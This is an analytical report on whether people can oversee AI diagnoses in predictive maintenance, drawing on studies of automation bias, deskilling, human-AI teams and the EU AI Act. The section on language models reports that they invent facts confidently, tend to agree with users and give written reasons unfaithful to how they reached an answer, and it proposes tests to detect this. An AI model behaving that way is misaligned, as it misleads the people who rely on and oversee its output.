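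A stated probability may not show whether a system is uncertain or ignorant. The system might give a pump a 50 percent chance of failure because half of several hundred similar pumps failed, or because its records contain no pump of this type. A technician should take the estimate seriously in the first case and rely on other evidence in the second. A message such as "no comparable machine on record" would make the difference clear. To test whether such messages are informative, the plant can compare diagnoses with the removed parts and check whether the system was wrong more often in the cases it had marked as uncertain.

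HAL's test meant waiting for a breakdown, but a system can also include smaller predictions in its warning that the crew can check before the repair. It might predict that the peak at 108 Hz will double in height within ten days. If the peak hasn't grown by then, the crew has some evidence against the 30-day estimate. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because bearings often change little for a long time and then deteriorate rapidly.

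Some predictions are hardly worth checking because they would probably come true even if the diagnosis were wrong. Suppose 14 percent of the bearings that set off a warning are cracked. If 80 percent of the cracked ones and 5 percent of the sound ones show a peak at 108 Hz, finding the peak raises the chance of a crack from 14 to 72 percent. Now suppose the technician instead checks the system's prediction that vibration is above normal, which is true of 95 percent of the cracked bearings and 80 percent of the sound ones. Confirming it raises the chance only to 16 percent, so the diagnosis is hardly more certain even though the system has passed the check.

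### Diagnoses written by language models

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can turn sensor readings and old work orders into a written diagnosis with reasons. At best, the diagnosis could include the frequency to look for, a comparison of the possible faults and a note of what is missing from the records, but a wrong diagnosis could read just as well.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that language models imitate experts through citations, orderly answers and a confident tone, and that they present invented facts in the same tone as real ones. Users may therefore mistake a polished answer for a reliable one. They also say that current models can't reliably express uncertainty, but the studies they cite are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may do better.

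In the chatbot experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the correct answers gave in to an unreliable source about three times as often after a discussion as after a one-line message. But a discussion takes longer than a message and puts some pressure on people to respond, so the difference may not be due to the chatbot's reasons. The study of doctors in Pakistan doesn't show the effect of reasons either, because it did not compare recommendations with and without them.

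Reasons that are easy to check don't help if nobody checks them. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. A lawyer can look up a case in minutes, and a false citation can have serious consequences for the lawyer, so based on the maze experiments, we would expect the lawyers to have checked. Perhaps it didn't occur to them that a program might invent a case. People can weigh the effort of checking against the risk of error only if they know that error is possible.

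The written reasons may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes how the model produced its output. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether someone can verify the answer. Suppose a model diagnoses an outer-race fault because the pump's records contain three earlier failures of that kind, but gives a peak at 108 Hz as its reason. If the technician looks and finds the peak, the diagnosis has good support, however the model arrived at it.

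Faithfulness matters more for the warnings that follow. A manager who thinks the model analyses vibration, when it actually relies on repair history, may trust it with a new pump that has no such history. Unfaithful explanations also occur outside language models. Müller and colleagues note that different methods of explaining the same image classifier can highlight strikingly different areas, so at least some of the explanations must be misleading. Senoner and colleagues tried two other methods on their X-rays and got similar heatmaps, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that any of the three was faithful.

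A plant can test a language model's reasons without knowing how the model works. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that these models tend to agree with their users. If a technician types "I suspect the coupling", the model might diagnose a coupling fault and justify it with a long discussion of the vibration data. The plant could submit the same data several times with the remark and several times without it. If the diagnosis regularly changes with the remark but the reasons never mention it, the reasons are incomplete. If the diagnosis stays the same, the remark probably didn't influence it, but some other detail that the reasons don't mention still could have.

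## Whether people who rely on a diagnosis can still oversee it

Suppose a technician looks for the peak at 108 Hz, finds nothing anywhere in the spectrum, and decides the warning is probably false. If she has only ten minutes for the job, or if only her manager can cancel a repair and he never does, she will replace the bearing anyway. The firm can say a person checks every warning, but her check has no effect.

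Human oversight means that a person can notice a system's errors and has the authority and means to stop or correct it. The person needs a source of evidence besides the system, the skill to judge that evidence, enough time, and permission to refuse. That permission must cover both leaving a machine running despite a warning and stopping a machine that the system rates as healthy. The second matters because most breakdowns in the American truck fleet came without a high-severity warning.

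Relying on a system can weaken all of these. In the automation-bias experiments, people looked at less of the evidence, or looked at it without taking it in. People may also have less time to check, because a firm that buys software to monitor its machines expects to pay for fewer hours of monitoring. A system can also produce more output than anyone could check. A technician with 45 of those trucks received about 6,000 fault codes a month, which would leave 96 seconds for each code in a 160-hour month, even if the technician did no repairs.

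Organizations may also restrict who is allowed to act on their own judgment of a diagnosis. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, describes a predictive maintenance project at a German carmaker's 1,500-person chassis division. In early tests, operators had to inspect the machine after every warning, and many warnings were false. Operators coped by collecting warnings and deciding which were urgent. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system or postpone a job, because they feared that staff would change the settings to give themselves less work. Operators objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines.

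### Bainbridge's irony

The best-known argument that automation erodes the skill needed to supervise it comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about operators of industrial processes such as chemical production. A firm automates a process because a computer controls it better than people do, then keeps an operator to watch the computer and take over when something goes wrong. But the operator learned to control the process through practice, which automation takes away. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and knowledge is harder to recall when it is seldom needed. Knowledge also develops only through use and feedback about whether it worked. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

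Bainbridge also thought that checking the computer's decisions could be impossible. If a firm uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, how well a plant's staff oversee a system in its first years may be a poor guide to how well their successors will oversee it twenty years later.

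The argument only partly fits predictive maintenance, which automates the decision about when a machine needs attention but leaves the repair to the crew. Technicians still open machines and handle worn parts, but they get less practice at finding a fault without being told where to look. They also have more time than Bainbridge's operators, who might have minutes or seconds to respond. A technician with a 30-day warning can take more readings or phone a colleague. If damage is too slight for anyone to sense, technicians never had the skill to detect it, and checking the diagnosis was an impossible task from the first day.

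Bainbridge's remedy was practice, either controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or using a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

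The most direct evidence on whether people get worse at finding faults comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced a tool for marking suspected growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

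Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, so the drop may reflect something else that changed between autumn and winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists general trends, different patients and the season as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection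 rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Another possible explanation is that the doctors may have been busier after the AI tool arrived, since the study includes 795 colonoscopies from before and 1,382 from after, counting those done with AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, although these were too rare for the study to detect a modest difference.

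A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away, and counted the patients with a polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before | With AI | After removal |
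|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after removal than before. But the result for the experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish one. The tool hadn't helped these doctors, so perhaps they never came to depend on it. Training with such a tool may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with one did better in their later work, but the study included only six people.

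If the Polish drop was real and the tool caused it, the doctors may have been looking less carefully. Three months seems too short for them to lose skills they had built up over decades. Less careful looking would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it would also mean that experience gives little protection.

There seems to be no equivalent study of maintenance technicians. A plant could run one by using a silent trial to test its crew. Each year, it would hide the warnings for some low-risk machines and count how many developing faults the crew finds without them.

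### When a human check adds accuracy

Many firms assume that a person and a system together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments, which measured people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*,

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

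where the numerator is the difference between two average scores, *s* is the standard deviation of the scores and *J* is a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| People and AI together, compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
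| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

In the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, AI usually helped people, but where the AI was better than they were, their involvement usually made its results worse. In more than 95 percent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent.

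A later review by the same team covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found that human-AI pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35 across 171 results). AI agents did most of the searching and reading for the review, and the human checks were small. The review excluded simple predictive models, so the 2024 figures are closer to the maintenance case.

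Both comparisons are a little unfair to the pairs, because whichever member of a pair did better alone in an experiment probably had some luck, and a plant can't choose the better one in advance unless it has measured both. The averages also don't show how good a particular technician's check needs to be.

The repair costs used earlier make that possible to work out. Suppose again that a repair costs $1,000 and prevents a $10,000 breakdown. Rejecting a false alarm saves $1,000, while rejecting a correct warning costs an extra $9,000. If a share *p* of warnings is right, and the technician rejects a share *r*ꜰ of the false alarms and *r*ᴛ of the correct warnings, the rejections save money when

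$$\frac{r_F}{r_T} > \frac{p\,(L - C)}{(1-p)\,C}$$

| Share of warnings that are right | The technician must reject false alarms at least this many times as often as correct warnings |
|---|---|
| 14% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 81 |

A technician whose doubts are only slightly better than chance can save the firm money with the poor system. Almost nobody could meet the standard for the good one by general judgement, but a technician might still meet it by knowing a specific fact that the system lacks, such as that somebody knocked the sensor loose yesterday. A plant with a very accurate system could therefore let technicians refuse a warning only for reasons of this kind, without asking them to second-guess every warning.

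People can also help by doing a different job from the system. If software watches the sensors while a technician walks the floor looking for leaks and loose bolts, each can find faults that the other would miss. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task. Their average result was positive but could easily have been due to chance. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the association may reflect other features of those experiments.

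### What European law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but neither article specifies how much time they should have.

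Most maintenance software probably isn't high-risk under the Act. The high-risk category covers software that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a lift, if EU law already requires an outside body to assess that product. It also covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A program that a bakery uses to decide when to change a conveyor bearing is very likely not high-risk, but one that a gas network uses to protect people from a compressor that might burst could well be. Aircraft and trains have their own EU safety laws, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to their safety components.

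The EU originally planned to apply these requirements from August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for products. An amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of these safeguards. The students in the life-support simulation knew that their aid could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output critically, but wrong advice still misled many of them. The power to reverse an output helps more, but only if the person can discover that the output is wrong.

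### An overseer in name only

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and when it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green would require institutions to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

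Green was writing about public services, where people often can't refuse an algorithm's decision about them. But a plant can use a technician's signature in the same way. If a supplier can't show how often its warnings are right, a contract that requires a qualified person to approve each repair may make the missing evidence look less serious, although that person doesn't have it either.

One reply is that oversight can be good or bad, and a firm can design it and test whether it works. Green's proposal also relies on this, since he asks for evidence and doesn't want to abolish human judgement. The disagreement is mostly about whether firms will run such tests before they rely on the result, and give up a system if its overseers fail.

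How well a technician can oversee a maintenance diagnosis depends a lot on what it claims. A plant can test whether its crew notices when the vibration spectrum contradicts a diagnosis, but it can't test in the same way whether the crew would notice that a predicted 30 days to failure should have been 90, because the crew has no evidence that would show the error. Green's objection is strongest when a firm relies on a technician's approval of such a prediction to keep a dangerous machine safe.

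### Judging first and measuring again

Researchers and practitioners have proposed several ways to make oversight more than a formal sign-off. Some require plant staff to find out more about each warning than others do.

| Arrangement | Main cost | What the plant has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Recording one's own judgement first | Extra inspections | Whether the part was damaged |
| A second, independent measurement | Another instrument | How reliable that instrument is |
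| Drills with planted errors | Staff time and some trust | Nothing more, since it planted the error |
| Protected overrides | Some careless refusals | How many of the refused machines fail |
| Joint review by technicians and analysts | Specialists' hours | Why the system gave the warning |

If technicians write down their own diagnosis before seeing the system's, the system can't influence it, and they get the practice that Bainbridge wanted them to have. Herrmann describes a version in which the user works out how to deal with a warning before asking the AI for its solution. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) recommends the same order for trainee surgeons, with occasional tests without AI. The idea comes partly from aviation, where pilots are expected to keep up their manual flying, but the article is an editorial and doesn't report a trial of the method.

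Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the order of work directly with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022), and the results are less encouraging. Radiologists who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. So committing to an answer first may make people more independent without making them better at spotting errors. By the table of ratios above, that independence would help at a plant with a poor system only if the technicians' own judgement were somewhat informative, and it would do harm at a plant with a very good system.

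In predictive maintenance, a technician usually visits a pump only because of a warning, which makes it hard to get her independent judgment. The plant could send her to three pumps, one with a warning and two without, and ask what she finds before telling her which one had the warning. This triples the number of visits, so the plant would probably do it only for a sample of warnings. If a workshop later dismantles the parts, the plant can compare her notes with the workshop's findings to see how accurate her diagnoses were.

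A second measurement needs no such follow-up. An operator listening to a machine and an accelerometer can both be wrong, but usually for different reasons. In one of the workflows Herrmann describes, a case can start with either the sensors or something an operator notices at the machine, and staff then check the suspicion against the AI system and at the plant.

That difference matters a great deal. Suppose that 14 percent of pumps with a warning are going to fail, and that an oil test finds metal in 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. A positive result raises the risk of failure to 66 percent, and a negative one lowers it to about 6 percent. Since repair is worthwhile above 10 percent, the result determines whether to repair the pump. Now suppose the oil test also reacts to the heavy load that caused many of the false alarms, so it is positive for half of the sound pumps. The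 risk is then 16 percent after a positive result and 11.5 percent after a negative one. The technician should repair the pump either way, so the test doesn't change the decision.

Before buying the instrument, a plant should therefore ask what could make both measurements wrong at once. It can find out by testing the instrument on healthy pumps that have already set off false alarms, because a test on ordinary healthy pumps would overstate the instrument's accuracy.

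### Planted errors

A drill can test whether an overseer notices mistakes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly adding an error to an AI's advice and seeing whether the user rejects it. Companies already send their staff fake scam emails for much the same reason. Investigators first choose an error that is significant but not too obvious, then assess the danger and make sure they can stop the drill before anyone acts on the advice. Afterwards they repair any harm and explain the exercise to the user. People who fail might get a warning at first, and a training course if they keep failing.

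This proposal has no trial results. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that staff may become anxious about tricks, trust the system too little, or turn to another AI that nobody monitors. In settings such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Plants should do the same with drills in which the system falsely reports that a damaged machine is healthy.

Bainbridge had already called it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would then stop trusting it. She mentions a study in which people did worse with computer help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Losing trust in a system with planted errors can be rational. If a system issues 100 warnings and 90 are right, adding five false ones cuts its accuracy to 86 percent. A technician who then trusts it less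 has correctly noticed a change the managers made. Planting false warnings would be pointless at a plant where 86 of 100 warnings are already false.

A safer drill uses recorded cases away from the live system. The plant keeps the readings from bearings it later opened, attaches a wrong diagnosis to some of them, and asks technicians to assess the whole set. This drill lacks the surprise that makes a secret one realistic, but it lets the plant include right and wrong warnings in realistic proportions. Technicians are then less likely to learn to reject too many warnings, as people did with the fake hotel reviews.

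Drills also need enough cases. If a technician catches four of five planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 28 to 99 percent, which is far too wide a range to judge one person's competence. If a crew catches 40 of 50, the range is about 66 to 90 percent, which is narrow enough for a manager to use.

A drill can only test whether technicians catch errors they could have discovered. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would solve better alone. Accepting a false failure date planted in a drill wouldn't count as over-reliance, because technicians have no better estimate of their own. A crew could therefore pass every drill and still be unable to oversee the failure dates the system predicts.

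### Refusing a warning and reviewing it together

Someone who notices an error in a warning may still follow it to avoid blame. A plant can reduce this risk by promising not to punish technicians who refuse a warning if they record what they checked and why they disagreed. Herrmann says employees need to know that colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it when they challenge the AI. He also says that anyone affected by the decision, such as a service team, must be able to understand it. He does not measure how often people then speak up. Protection could also encourage careless refusals, which worried the carmaker's managers.

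A plant can check whether its crew is right to ignore warnings without knowing whether any single warning was true. Because the crew chose which warnings to ignore, those warnings are a misleading sample for judging the system but the right one for judging the crew's decisions. The machines keep running, so the plant can count how many fail within the period stated in the warning. At the same costs as before, ignoring the warnings saves money if fewer than 10 percent of those machines fail. If only one of 60 fails, the crew's decisions are very probably sound, because a true failure rate of 10 percent would produce one failure or none less than 2 percent of the time.

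This check works for failure dates as well as for diagnoses, but only for machines that the plant can do without. It also does not count the false alarms that the crew accepted, so a technician who rejects only one obviously wrong warning a year will have a perfect record while providing very little oversight.

Joint review addresses the problem that one person may not have all the relevant knowledge. Herrmann's other case is a pump manufacturer that monitors pumps at its customers' sites. Its software issues warnings when readings cross set thresholds, and a machine-learning program looks for unusual patterns that no threshold covers. When the program finds one, data analysts work out which readings caused it, and service technicians judge whether it is a real problem or something rare but normal. If they understand the cause, they protect the customer's pump and may add a rule to the threshold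 software so that it can recognise the same pattern and display the reason.

The Swiss railway technicians had no such meeting, and Harry's theory about the oil went no further than the break room. At the pump maker, an analyst could have checked whether the current really changed after servicing. But the review takes time from two kinds of specialist, and Herrmann stresses that managers have to set that time aside. A plant with 6,000 messages a month could review only a few of them.

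Herrmann based both cases on interviews and group discussions, and some of the arrangements he describes were only options staff were considering. He gives no figures for breakdowns or false alarms, so the cases show that such reviews are feasible but not that they improve decisions. Technicians and analysts can also agree on a convincing but wrong explanation. Turning their conclusion into a rule makes it easier to test, because the firm can check which pumps the rule would have flagged in old records. However, those records won't include the failures that earlier repairs prevented.
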